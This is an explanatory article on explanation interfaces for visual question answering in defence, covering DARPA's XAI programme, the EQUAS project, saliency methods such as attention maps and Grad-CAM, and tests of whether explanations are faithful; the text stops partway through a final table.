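# Explainable question answering and explanation interfaces for deep learning in defence

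## What is an explanation interface, and why did defence agencies fund research on them?

An explanation interface is the part of a computer system that shows users reasons for the system's output and, in some designs, lets them change those reasons. For example, an image analyst studying an aerial photograph of a village on a river might ask, "Is there a thatched roof on the right of the river?" If the system only answers yes, she has little basis for deciding whether to put the roof in a report, ask for a closer picture or drop the matter. An explanation interface could add a sentence of justification, a saliency map (an overlay that marks the image regions credited with the answer), or a note that the system does badly on small buildings.

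Her question comes from *RSVQA* (Lobry, Marcos and colleagues, 2020), which brought visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a free-form question about an image, to satellite and aerial pictures. Until then, an organisation that wanted to find thatched roofs needed an expert to build a detector for them. Lobry and colleagues wanted one system that anybody could query in ordinary language. In their model, one network turns the picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for the question, a fusion step combines the two lists, and a final component picks the answer. Both networks are deep, meaning that they have many layers of simple arithmetic units joined by weights. Training adjusts these weights, example by example, until the outputs match the right answers. Nobody writes a rule for recognising thatch, and whatever the network has learned about roofs is spread across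 its weights, so an engineer can't find a recognisable reason for an answer by reading them.

The training examples are another reason for the analyst to be cautious. Lobry and colleagues generated them automatically from OpenStreetMap, a map maintained by volunteers. They produced about 1.07 million question-and-answer pairs for aerial photographs with a resolution of 15 centimetres, and 77,232 for satellite images with a resolution of 10 metres. For a question about presence, their program counted the matching objects on the map and checked whether the count exceeded zero. The answer treated as correct therefore came from the map, even if the object was not visible in the image, as with small houses at 10 metres. One answer in the satellite set was a count of 17,139 objects in an image of 65,536 pixels, which Lobry and colleagues considered impossible to make out in most cases. A network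 trained on such pairs may learn to give the expected answer based on something other than what is visible.

Newer systems replace the purpose-built parts with a vision-language model, a general network that handles pictures and text together. *SATGround* (2025) tests one on 62,554 question-and-answer pairs about aerial images without first training it on that dataset. The questions include the same type as before ("Is there a grass area on the right of a commercial building?") and comparisons of quantity, which are harder because they need arithmetic as well as detection. The analyst still has to make a decision based on a short answer.

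An explanation can be local, covering one answer such as the "yes" about the roof, or global, describing how the system behaves in general. *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a global explanation for a VQA system: the system is likely to be wrong when the answer depends on reading letters or numbers. Either kind can improve the user's mental model, her working idea of what the system can do and where it fails. With a good mental model, she follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Following it when it is wrong is over-reliance, and a convincing explanation of a wrong answer makes this more likely.

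### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

A faithful explanation reflects how the model produced its output, whereas a plausible one convinces the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) stressed this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* because researchers often conflated the two. Suppose engineers train a second network to imitate explanations that people wrote for similar questions. It will write convincing explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to the computation behind the first network's answer. That answer may have rested on a superficial correlation in the data, such as questions beginning "Is there" usually having the answer "yes". Ferguson and colleagues list reliance on such correlations among the known faults of VQA models.

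The sentence about the roof may correctly locate the thatch and still misdescribe the model, if the model based its answer on something else. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a paper on vision-and-language tasks, defines faithfulness as accuracy about the model's decision process, regardless of whether the explanation gives a correct argument for the answer.

An explanation can help an analyst decide well even if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that explains its output by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users do better with these highlights because the sensible-looking ones accompany the right answers, but every highlight is a false claim about what the model relied on. Better user performance is therefore no evidence that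 an explanation is faithful. The benefit also lasts only as long as good-looking explanations accompany right answers, and a new sensor or an unfamiliar region could end that without any visible sign. In some settings, the false claim is itself the harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a forecast that a prisoner will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that an explanation that is both plausible and unfaithful may be the worst outcome in that setting.

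Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot show that it is faithful to the model, because a person who could see that it matched the model would hardly need it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be independent, meaning that it could refute the explanation. Some methods fail a basic check of this kind because they produce the same explanation after researchers randomise the model's weights. The problem has become worse with language models, which write fluently whatever their answer is based on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive, unfaithful explanations can hide spurious correlations and unsupported use of evidence, and that every test of faithfulness is a proxy because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any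 explanation could be wholly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input.

### What DARPA asked for

The largest part of the early defence work on these problems came from one programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA began planning it in 2015 and spent a year surveying researchers and possible strategies, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The agency's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, issued on 10 August 2016, described the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early systems reasoned by logical inference over symbols that a person could more or less read, so the trace of their steps could serve as an explanation, but they were expensive to build and failed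 in real conditions. Systems that learn from data performed much better but left no such trace.

David Gunning, the DARPA manager who created the programme, told AFCEA, the armed forces communications association, that a black box may be good enough for many commercial applications, but that some government, military and medical users need to know how the system approached a decision. Since he includes medical users, the need for an explanation seems to depend on how much harm a mistake could do rather than on whether the user is military.

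DARPA illustrated the need for explanations with two users. One is an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm that searches large bodies of data. She must weed out its false alarms, notice drift (a gradual mismatch between model and data), and judge whether each recommended item supports or contradicts her hypothesis. The other is an operator who tests an autonomous vehicle and must decide how and when to use it on later missions, some of which its designers never foresaw. These cases became the programme's two problem areas, data analysis and autonomy.

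*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides presented to prospective bidders the day after the call appeared, describes an analyst and an operator who receive explanations at different times. The analyst reads the reasons for a recommendation ("Two trucks performing a loading activity") before deciding whether to report it. The operator reads the explanation in a review after the mission, then chooses which future tasks to delegate. The slides also list six questions that users of AI could not get answered, and what a user with an explanation interface should be able to say instead.

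| The user's question | What the user should be able to say | Kind of explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did you do that?" | "I understand why" | Local |
| "Why not something else?" | "I understand why not" | Local, by contrast with the rejected alternative |
| "When do you succeed?" | "I know when you succeed" | Global |
| "When do you fail?" | "I know when you fail" | Global |
| "When can I trust you?" | "I know when to trust you" | Global, applied to the case in hand |
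| "How do I correct an error?" | "I know why you erred" | Account of an error, ideally with a means to correct it |

Half of the questions are about the system in general, and an overlay on a single photograph cannot answer them. "Why not something else?" leads towards counterfactual explanations, which show what change to the input would have changed the output. The reply in the last row does not fully answer its question, because a user may know why a system erred and still be unable to correct it. This gap was probably deliberate, since Gunning marked correction "perhaps" in his statement of the concept, and DARPA expected correction to be beyond most machine learning techniques of the time.

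DARPA cited earlier work on explanation interfaces by Kulesza and colleagues (2015), who had written down principles of explanation, built a prototype from them and tested it on users. The prototype explained a naive Bayes text classifier, a very simple model that adds up the evidence from individual words. DARPA wanted the same methodical approach for far more complex models. The design was to start from the user's task and mental model, and to include a dialogue in which the user could question an explanation and explore it further. DARPA also wanted each team to develop the model and interface together, because it expected breakthroughs to come from combining machine learning with human-computer interaction research.

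It suggested three routes to a model that an interface could explain:

- Deep explanation: change a deep network, or its training, so that it learns features a person can recognise, or train a second network to generate explanations.
- Interpretable models: use techniques that learn a more readable structure from the start, such as lists of rules or models of cause and effect.
- Model induction: treat any model as a black box, vary its inputs, watch its outputs, and infer a simpler model that behaves approximately the same way.

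Under model induction, DARPA also allowed for "story generation" that would arrive at "plausible explanations" of a system's reasoning. By Jacovi and Goldberg's later standard, this encourages persuasive accounts with no guarantee of faithfulness, and the second network under deep explanation carries the same risk.

### Who did the work

The programme started in May 2017 and ended in 2021. DARPA divided it into 18 months of technology demonstrations and 30 months of evaluation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 progress report by Gunning and Aha, lists eleven technical teams, each of which had to supply both an explainable model and an explanation interface. The University of California at Berkeley, the University of California at Los Angeles and the company Charles River Analytics worked on both autonomy and data analysis. Oregon State University, Carnegie Mellon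 University and the Palo Alto Research Center worked on autonomy alone. SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Rutgers, Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Dallas worked on data analysis.

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of what makes a person satisfied with an explanation of how a complex system works and why it acted as it did. DARPA had hoped the team would produce a computational model that could predict which explanations would help. That proved too ambitious, and according to Gunning and colleagues the team produced descriptive models instead, which the other teams used to design their user studies. The Naval Research Laboratory was the government's independent evaluator, responsible for assessing whether the explanations helped people.

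### Did explainability have to cost accuracy?

DARPA built the programme on the assumption that there is an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. In its call for proposals, DARPA wrote that the methods that perform best, such as deep learning, are often the hardest to explain, and that those that are easiest to explain, such as decision trees, are less accurate. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that a user can follow for any case, whereas a deep network has no such steps to follow but handles photographs far better. If the tension is real, no single method will suit every mission, so DARPA set out to fund a range of methods from which later developers could choose according to how much accuracy they could give up.

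There was little evidence for the assumption. Gunning illustrated it with a chart that placed deep learning high on accuracy and low on explainability, decision trees at the opposite corner, and a dozen or so other techniques between. He labelled the explainability axis "notional". In 2019, Gunning and Aha called the whole graph "notional" and made the milder claim that there "seems to be" a tension between accuracy and explainability. The chart reflected a common impression among researchers and was not based on measurements. Its ranking of techniques by explainability is also open to question, since Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" must be verified. Researchers had made that claim about attention maps, the weights a model places on parts of its input, before later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

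By the end of the programme, its managers had partly changed their minds. Gunning and colleagues reported evidence in 2021 that explainability can improve performance. They reasoned that learning to explain its answers gives a system extra supervision, which pushes it towards better internal representations. The training procedure either penalises the system for bad explanations as well as bad answers, or supplies extra data about what matters in each example. The researchers added that this benefit may not hold in all cases and that much work remained to establish when it does.

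The chart compared different families of model, whereas what the managers came to believe concerns a single deep network trained with and without explanations. This narrower finding doesn't refute the chart, since decision trees may still perform badly on photographs. It is arguably more useful to somebody buying a military system, because buyers seldom choose between a deep network and a decision tree. But it doesn't show that the explanations are faithful, because a network can gain accuracy from training on explanations and still produce ones that misdescribe how it reached an answer.

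### EQUAS

The project that comes closest to the case of the analyst and her photograph is the Explainable Question Answering System, or EQUAS. Raytheon BBN, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that belonged to the defence contractor Raytheon, led the project. Its partners were the Georgia Institute of Technology, the University of Texas at Austin and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *EQUAS* (2017), a federal award notice, records a $5,934,732 contract with Raytheon BBN dated 3 November 2017. Ferguson and colleagues say the project lasted three and a half years, so the contract averaged about $1.7 million a year, towards the upper end of the $800,000 to $2 million that Gunning had told bidders to expect.

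The planned system would take unrestricted questions about images and other media and let the user explore the reasons for each answer. Gunning and Aha describe four kinds of explanation. The system would make plain statements, such as that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. This required a network in which researchers had matched individual units to concepts like "wheel". The system would also highlight the regions of the picture tied to the units that most influenced the answer, retrieve similar cases from its training data, and show why it had rejected the alternatives. The user could move among the four kinds and examine the evidence behind each. The team later switched to explanations that users could edit.

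Raytheon (2018) announced the project publicly in August of that year, while the technology was still at an early stage. William Ferguson, who led the research, gave the example of a doctor whose AI system reports cancer on a lung X-ray. She asks why, and the system highlights shadows she had dismissed as artefacts of the X-ray process. She can then make a diagnosis, investigate further, or conclude that the system is wrong and disregard its report. In this example, the explanation directs her to evidence she can examine herself, so her judgement need not depend on whether the highlights accurately show how the system reached its answer.

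Ferguson described the goal more loosely, as showing enough of how the system reached its answer "so users feel comfortable acting on the system's recommendation". DARPA had asked for appropriate trust, so a good explanation should make users uncomfortable acting on a wrong recommendation. For such cases, Raytheon promised that a later version of EQUAS would monitor itself and report the factors that limited its ability to make reliable recommendations. The company presented this mainly as a way to help developers, who could then add data or change the processing, but it would be at least as useful to the analyst with the photograph.

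## How does a visual question-answering network explain its answer?

SRI International, one of the teams in DARPA's programme, built an interface that can explain the same answer with a heat map, a set of boxes, a diagram or a sentence. The network behind it follows a 2017 design and is simple enough to trace from start to finish. Given a photograph of a woman playing tennis and the question "What is this game?", the network answers "tennis". The heat map comes from the arithmetic that produced the answer, but much of the content of the other explanations comes from descriptions that people wrote of the photograph beforehand, which a new reconnaissance image will not have.

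### From photograph to answer

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) describes the network. An image encoder, which is a widely used type of deep network called a ResNet, takes a picture of 224 × 224 pixels and returns a 14 × 14 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. Each cell corresponds to a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, and its numbers represent the visual patterns the encoder detected in and around that patch. A question encoder processes a question of up to 15 words, updating a summary after each word. The final summary is a list of 512 numbers.

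The network then decides how much each of the 196 cells should count for this question. Kazemi and Elqursh (2017), in *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer*, set out the mathematics of this step in a very similar model at Google. For each cell *l*, a small network *F* computes a relevance score from the question summary *s* and the cell's numbers *φ<sub>l</sub>*. The model converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses them to blend the cells into a single list *x*:

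$$\alpha_l = \frac{e^{F(s,\phi_l)}}{\sum_m e^{F(s,\phi_m)}}, \qquad x = \sum_l \alpha_l\,\phi_l$$

If there were only four cells, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their weights would be about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, so the blend would consist mostly of the first cell. A classifier takes the blend and the question summary and assigns a probability to each of 3,000 possible answers, with "tennis" receiving the highest.

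Kazemi and Elqursh's network can choose only from the 3,000 most frequent answers in the training data, which covered 92% of the answers in their validation set. If an analyst asks it to name a type of vehicle that does not appear in the training data, it will give the highest-scoring wrong answer, and the interface will explain that answer.

The input size also limits military use. An aerial photograph 4,480 pixels wide with a resolution of 15 centimetres has to shrink twentyfold to fit. Each pixel then covers 3 metres of ground, so a six-metre hut is two pixels wide. A grid cell covers 48 metres and, when highlighted, may contain a whole farmyard. The analyst would have to crop the photograph before asking about a roof.

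### What SRI's interface shows

The attention map is the simplest explanation to produce. The interface enlarges the grid of weights to the size of the picture and lays it on top. Ghosh, Burachas and colleagues (2019) used the tennis question as an example in *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Visual Question Answering*. Their grid was coarser, at 7 × 7, and the highlighted region contained the racket.

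The weights in the formula above always add up to one, so some part of the picture must receive weight even if the object the question asks about is absent. The network also computes the weights before the classifier chooses an answer, so the map would be the same for "tennis", "badminton" or any other answer. The map can suggest which parts of the picture influenced the decision, but not why the classifier chose one answer over another.

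A highlighted patch may also cover a racket, a hand and some of the court at once. Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Explain That?*, therefore added a second image encoder, Mask R-CNN, which proposes separate objects, and had the network weight objects as well as grid cells. Both sets of features fed the classifier, so the object weights were part of the computation behind the answer. Alipour and colleagues used the object encoder only to produce explanations and left the answering to the ResNet. Their explanations outline the racket more neatly than a grid patch does, but the outline comes from a parallel computation that did not produce the answer.

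The other explanations in SRI's interface depend on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs that people have annotated. It has more than 100,000 images, with an average of 21 objects, 18 attributes and 18 relationships between objects in each, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024). Annotators drew a box around each object and wrote short descriptions of regions, such as "a tennis player hitting a ball".

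The interface averages the attention weights inside each human-drawn box and shows the five boxes with the highest averages. It also keeps only the objects with high attention in the scene graph, a diagram in which points represent objects and lines represent the relationships between them. The user can click on an object in the diagram to find it in the picture.

The sentence takes more work. Ghosh and colleagues rank every human-written description *D* of a region *R* by a score:

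$$\text{score} = \text{attention}(R) \times \text{LM}(D) \times \sqrt{\text{length}(D)} \times \frac{1}{\log(\text{area}(R))}$$

Here "attention" is the total weight inside the region, and "LM" is a language model's estimate of how well the description fits the question and answer as English. The program puts "The picture shows:" in front of the highest-scoring description. For the tennis question, the top five descriptions included "a tennis court", "a tennis player hitting a ball" and the less useful "a blue and white tennis shoe".

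The last term is meant to favour small regions, but its effect is weak. A region that covers a whole 224-pixel-square picture receives all the attention, and a region of 1,000 pixels would need about 64% of the attention to score as high, other things being equal. The language-model term rewards descriptions that sound right next to the answer, whatever the network relied on. The attention term makes the explanations more relevant, at least in the researchers' own judgement. When four members of the group rated explanations for about 220 questions, those chosen with attention scored better than those chosen by language alone in 52% of cases and worse in 28%.

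Ghosh and colleagues also wrote a fallback for pictures that have a scene graph but no descriptions. It follows the relationships from object to object and strings them together. When the question was where a picture was taken and the answer was "in an office", it produced "keyboard with keys, filing cabinet with drawer, bag on desk" and so on. This is closer to a list of objects than a reason, but software can build a scene graph without human annotators.

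Ray and colleagues offered an explanation that needs no description of the image. Their program finds five questions close in meaning to the user's, excluding paraphrases, and has the network answer them about the same image. If the network answers "tennis" when asked about the game but "surfboards" when asked what the players are holding, the user has reason to doubt it. These extra answers do not reveal how the network reached the original one, but they are its own outputs, so they cannot misdescribe it in the way that a borrowed sentence can.

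| Explanation | Where it comes from | Human annotation of the picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | The network's own weights | Not needed |
| Object-level attention | Weights on the objects that a detector proposes | Not needed, but people must have labelled the detector's training pictures |
| Related questions and answers | The network's answers to a bank of existing questions | Not needed |
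| Five boxes | Human-drawn boxes, ranked by attention | Needed |
| Filtered scene graph | Human-recorded objects and relationships, filtered by attention | Needed |
| Sentence | Human-written descriptions, ranked by attention and a language model | Needed |

A detector would have to supply the boxes and the graph for a new military image. A detector trained on everyday photographs is unlikely to distinguish a radar vehicle from a lorry, and any mistake it made would appear in the explanation even if the question-answering network did not make the same mistake.

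### Grad-CAM

Some networks have no attention step, so they cannot produce an attention map. For example, the model that Lobry and colleagues built for satellite pictures condenses the whole picture into a single list of numbers, which leaves no grid of weights to display. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed *Grad-CAM*, which does not need an attention step. It applies to any convolutional network, meaning one that slides small pattern detectors across the picture, and does not require retraining.

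Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of values that record how strongly its pattern appears in each place. For a chosen answer *c*, Grad-CAM asks how the answer's score *y<sup>c</sup>* would change if each value in feature map *A<sup>k</sup>* rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all *Z* cells of the map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, and replaces negative totals with zero (the step written as ReLU):

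$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

A small invented example has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells and the answer "yes" to the question about the thatched roof.

| Cell | Map 1 value | Map 1 gradient | Map 2 value | Map 2 gradient | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 5 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
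| Top right | 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.3 | 2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The gradients of map 1 average 0.2 and those of map 2 average −0.1, so the weighted sum in the top left cell is 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9. The overlay is brightest in the top left, dimmer in the bottom right and blank elsewhere.

This overlay depends on the answer, unlike the attention map. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a VQA model about the colour of a fire hydrant. For "red", Grad-CAM highlighted the red lower part, for "yellow" it highlighted the yellow cap, and for "yellow and red" it highlighted the whole hydrant. A user can therefore see the evidence for an answer other than the network's own. Grad-CAM will also highlight supporting regions for a wrong answer, and they may look reasonable.

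Selvaraju and colleagues also reversed the sign of the gradients to find the regions that count against an answer. In the example, this would highlight the top right and bottom left cells. Removing the contents of those cells should increase the network's confidence in "yes". This is a simple counterfactual explanation, although it does not specify what should replace the removed region.

### Swapping regions between pictures

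Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, filled that gap by taking the replacement from a second picture. Their explanations take the form "if this part of your picture looked like that part of this other picture, the system would have given the other answer". Ferguson and colleagues count the method among the results of EQUAS.

The procedure starts with the user's picture *I*, which the network assigns to class *c*, and a distractor picture *I′*, which it assigns to a different class *c′*. The encoder *f* turns each of them into a grid of features. The edited grid is

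$$f(I^*) = (1-a)\circ f(I) + a\circ P f(I')$$

where *a* contains a 1 for every cell to be replaced and a 0 for every cell to be kept, *P* rearranges the distractor's cells so that any of them can move to any position, and ∘ means cell-by-cell multiplication. The aim is to change the network's decision with as few replacements as possible. Trying every combination would take too long, so the program works greedily. It tries each distractor cell in each position, runs the rest of the network every time, and keeps the single swap that most raises the probability of *c′*. It repeats this until the decision changes.

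Goyal and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, including one that recognises 200 species of bird from a 7 × 7 grid. The first swap on that grid has 2,401 (49 × 49) candidates. On average, the program needed 7.4 swaps to turn one bird into another species chosen at random, and 5.3 to turn it into a similar species. Handwritten digits needed an average of 2.67. Many of the swaps made sense to a person, such as exchanging a patch of wing for one with a yellow spot. In one failure, the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs.

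They call their method "faithful by design" because it runs the network itself instead of training another one to explain it. The claim holds for the complete set of swaps, which demonstrably changes the output, but it is weaker for the illustrations a user is likely to see. These usually show only the best single swap, which on average was not enough to change the predicted species. The program also swaps features, not pixels, so the composite picture is only an illustration, and the edited grid may not match any possible photograph. The network's response to such an input is still accurate information about the network, but it is not always useful to an analyst.

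Goyal and colleagues did not test the method on VQA, where it would need a distractor image for which the network gives a different answer to the same question. Kabir and colleagues explain that the second version of the standard VQA dataset pairs similar images that have different answers to the same question, so it would readily supply distractors. An intelligence agency would need its own archive of comparable scenes. For the question about the thatched roof, a good distractor would be an image of a similar village from a similar angle, for which the network answers "no".

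Ferguson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that these explanations taught people to tell birds apart more effectively than Grad-CAM did. The original experiment supports this only weakly, because the difference in test scores (78.77% against 74.29%) was significant only at a 51% confidence level.

### Making reasons compete

None of these methods can express a reason such as "the writing on the train is Japanese". Some researchers therefore trained networks to write explanations. In *VQA-E*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2018) automatically created the large number of examples they needed by merging each question and answer with the most relevant of the captions that people had written for the picture. This gave acceptable explanations for 269,786 question-answer pairs, or 41% of the dataset. It worked for 90% of questions beginning "what sport is", but only 4% of those beginning "do you", since captions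 rarely contain opinions or common sense.

The network uses the weighted image features and the question to predict an answer and write a sentence at the same time, but nothing forces the two to agree. On a five-point scale, human judges gave its sentences 3.67 for correctness and 3.24 for relevance to the question and answer, compared with 4.78 and 4.23 for the examples it had learned from.

The EQUAS researchers at the University of Texas gave explanations a part in choosing the answer. Wu, Chen and Mooney (2020), in *Improving VQA and its Explanations by Comparing Competing Explanations*, used VQA-X, a dataset of harder questions with explanations that people had written directly. Their system works in four steps:

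1. An ordinary VQA network proposes its ten most likely answers.
2. For each one, the system retrieves eight human explanations from training examples that had the same answer and a similar picture and question.
3. A second network, the verifier, scores from 0 to 1 how well each explanation supports the answer, given the picture and the question.
4. The system multiplies the original confidence in each answer by the score of its best explanation and chooses the highest product.

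In one example, the picture shows a train and the question is "Is this in an Asian country?" The network first answered "no", with a confidence of 0.88 against 0.79 for "yes". The explanations retrieved for "no" included "The wording on the train is in English", and their best verification score was 0.17. Those for "yes" included "The signs are all in Japanese", and their best score was 0.97. Multiplying each answer's confidence by its best verification score gives 0.15 for "no" and 0.77 for "yes", so the system changed its answer to "yes", which was correct.

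Wu and colleagues trained the verifier on human explanations matched with the correct picture, question and answer. They also replaced the picture, question, answer or explanation with a wrong one and penalised the verifier for giving a high score. They tested the method on two base models, Up-Down, which weights detected objects, and LXMERT, a larger model with many layers of attention. With training on VQA-X alone, accuracy rose 4.5 points for Up-Down, from 74.2% to 78.7%, and 1.2 points for LXMERT, from 76.8% to 78.0%. When they first trained the base models on the much larger standard dataset, the gains were 1.8 points for Up-Down and 1.0 for LXMERT.

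Most of the improvement came from training on the explanations. Up-Down reached 77.8% when Wu and colleagues trained it with the explanations but left out the multiplication, so the final comparison of reasons added only 0.9 points. This fits what DARPA's programme managers concluded in 2021 about training on explanations.

Wu and colleagues also used the retrieved sentences to help a network write new explanations. In the original paper, three judges compared each machine explanation with a human one, and an explanation earned two points for a win and one for a tie. The score is the machine's total divided by the human total, so 100% would mean equality. The new system scored 55.6% and the group's earlier system 49.5%, which means they took about 36% and 33% of all the points. The improvement was modest, and people still clearly preferred human explanations. Ferguson and colleagues describe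 the scores differently, reporting that human judges rated the new explanations "as good as or better than human explanations 55.6% of the time".

The verification scores are more faithful than most written explanations because they help to determine the answer. The retrieved sentences, however, describe other photographs. "The signs are all in Japanese" was true of some other train, and an interface that displayed it beside this one would be presenting evidence that may not be in the picture. Wu and colleagues had only explanations of correct answers to train on, so when the network gives a wrong answer, its written explanation tends to support the right one. An analyst might find that useful, since an explanation that contradicts the answer is a warning. Wu and colleagues were more worried that a reasonable explanation would persuade the user to accept a wrong answer.

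### Do the overlays show what the network used?

The attention map is plausibly faithful because its weights are part of the computation, and a cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the blend. But the numbers in a cell already include information from the surrounding area, so the highlighted patch may not contain what mattered. The question summary also reaches the classifier by a route that bypasses the picture. Kabir and colleagues note that "tennis" is the most frequent answer to "what sport" questions in the first VQA dataset. A network could therefore get the tennis photograph right from the question alone and still display a map that highlights the racket.

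Kazemi and Elqursh's results suggest that the attention weights may matter little. When they replaced the attention step with a plain average over all cells and retrained the model, accuracy fell only from 60.95% to 57.72%, so for most questions a network can do equally well without selecting any region. In language research, Jain and Wallace found in *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019) that they could often give a text classifier very different attention weights without changing its output much. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* (2019) that a trained model would not produce weights adjusted separately for each example, and that a second explanation does not make the first one false. Under either argument, an analyst still needs a test for her own model.

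Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM's faithfulness on an image classifier, not a VQA model. They covered parts of each picture, measured how much the classifier's score changed, and compared the result with Grad-CAM's overlay. Across 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both methods put the regions in the same order of importance. Earlier methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220. Grad-CAM was therefore more faithful than those methods by this measure, but its overlays still agreed only loosely with the effect of covering regions.

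A sharper variant, Guided Grad-CAM, scored slightly higher, at 0.261. It multiplies the overlay by the output of another method, guided backpropagation, to bring out fine detail such as a cat's stripes. Selvaraju and colleagues used this variant in their studies of users' trust. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) later applied the randomisation check, randomising a trained network's weights layer by layer from the output end. Plain Grad-CAM passed, because its maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced much the same crisp outlines even after the upper layers had become random, so those outlines depended little on what the upper layers had learned.

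Grad-CAM can pass the check and still be unfaithful, as the roof example shows. In the top left cell, map 1 has a gradient of zero, so a small change in its value there would not affect the score. Grad-CAM still makes this cell the brightest, because it applies the average gradient to every cell. Multiplying each value by its own gradient instead gives −0.1 for the top left, 0.1 for the top right, −0.6 for the bottom left and 0.8 for the bottom right. If the rest of the network is a weighted sum, these are the cells' exact contributions to the score, and most of the support for "yes" comes from the bottom right. *Use HiResCAM Instead of Grad-CAM for Faithful Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) identified this fault and proposed the cell-by-cell method as a remedy, though it is guaranteed to be faithful only for certain architectures.

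Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It concerns methods that divide a model's output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the total, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For models as flexible as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a change in the input. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, whose values do not add up to the output, but its practical lesson still applies. A user who wants to know whether the answer depends on the roof should change the roof and run the model again.

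Yona and Greenfeld raised a reasonable objection to the sanity checks in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), arguing that the choice of task confounded the original experiment. If a photograph contains one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to its outline, so similar maps do not prove that the method ignores the model. In experiments on simple tasks they designed, they found that some of the earlier conclusions could be artefacts. This weakens the case against particular methods but is not evidence for them. An overlay is best treated as a suggestion of where to look, which the analyst can check by covering the highlighted region and asking the question again.

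### What carries over to multimodal language models

Most current systems that answer questions about images, including overhead images, are multimodal language models. They cut the image into patches, convert each patch into a form that a language model can process alongside words, and write the answer piece by piece rather than choosing it from a fixed list of 3,000. They have no single attention step to display, because they have many layers, each with many sets of attention weights. The interface designer has to choose or combine these sets, and different choices give different maps.

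These maps still contain information. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues found in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) that several models attended to the right part of a picture even when they answered wrongly. A well-placed highlight is therefore not a reliable sign that the answer is right, as Li and colleagues warned in 2018 about much simpler networks. The models struggled mainly with small details, and cropping the picture to the region that attention or gradients indicated improved their answers without retraining. This matters for overhead images, where the object in question is often tiny.

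Gradient methods still work if the user can access the model's internals. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to whole captions by using the probability of the generated text instead of a single answer's score. Longer answers are harder to explain because each word depends on earlier words as well as the picture. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025) estimates how much of a word's map is left over from earlier words and subtracts it. An agency that can reach a model only through a vendor's interface usually gets neither gradients nor attention weights, so it cannot produce any of these overlays.

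Some models can draw a box around an object that the user names. *SATGround* adds a dedicated component for this to a vision-language model for satellite images. SRI's boxes were hard to use on new pictures mainly because they required human annotators, which these models do not need. However, the box is an additional output and does not show what produced the answer.

The methods that treat the model as a black box carry over most easily. Ray and colleagues' related questions need only a model that answers questions. Covering a region and asking again needs only a picture editor, and it can refute an explanation. If the model still reports a thatched roof after the analyst has painted over the only one, its answer did not depend on that roof. Region swapping would work similarly with pixels from a second photograph, though the visible seams might affect the answer. Wu and colleagues' competition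 between reasons is also easy to imitate by having the model argue for each possible answer before it chooses. The reasons would then be about the right picture, but the same model would write and judge them, without a separate verifier trained to reject mismatched explanations.

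## How is an explanation interface built to meet the demands of a mission?

An analyst at a desk can paint over the thatched roof in the image and ask the model again, but a drone operator watching an armoured vehicle approach may have only a few seconds, a poor video link and a model that its vendor will not let anyone inspect. Designers have to decide which explanations are still worth giving in such conditions, and every option has drawbacks.

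| Demand | Design response | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Users with different jobs | Record the evidence once and give each user a different view of it | Storage, and more screens to design and test |
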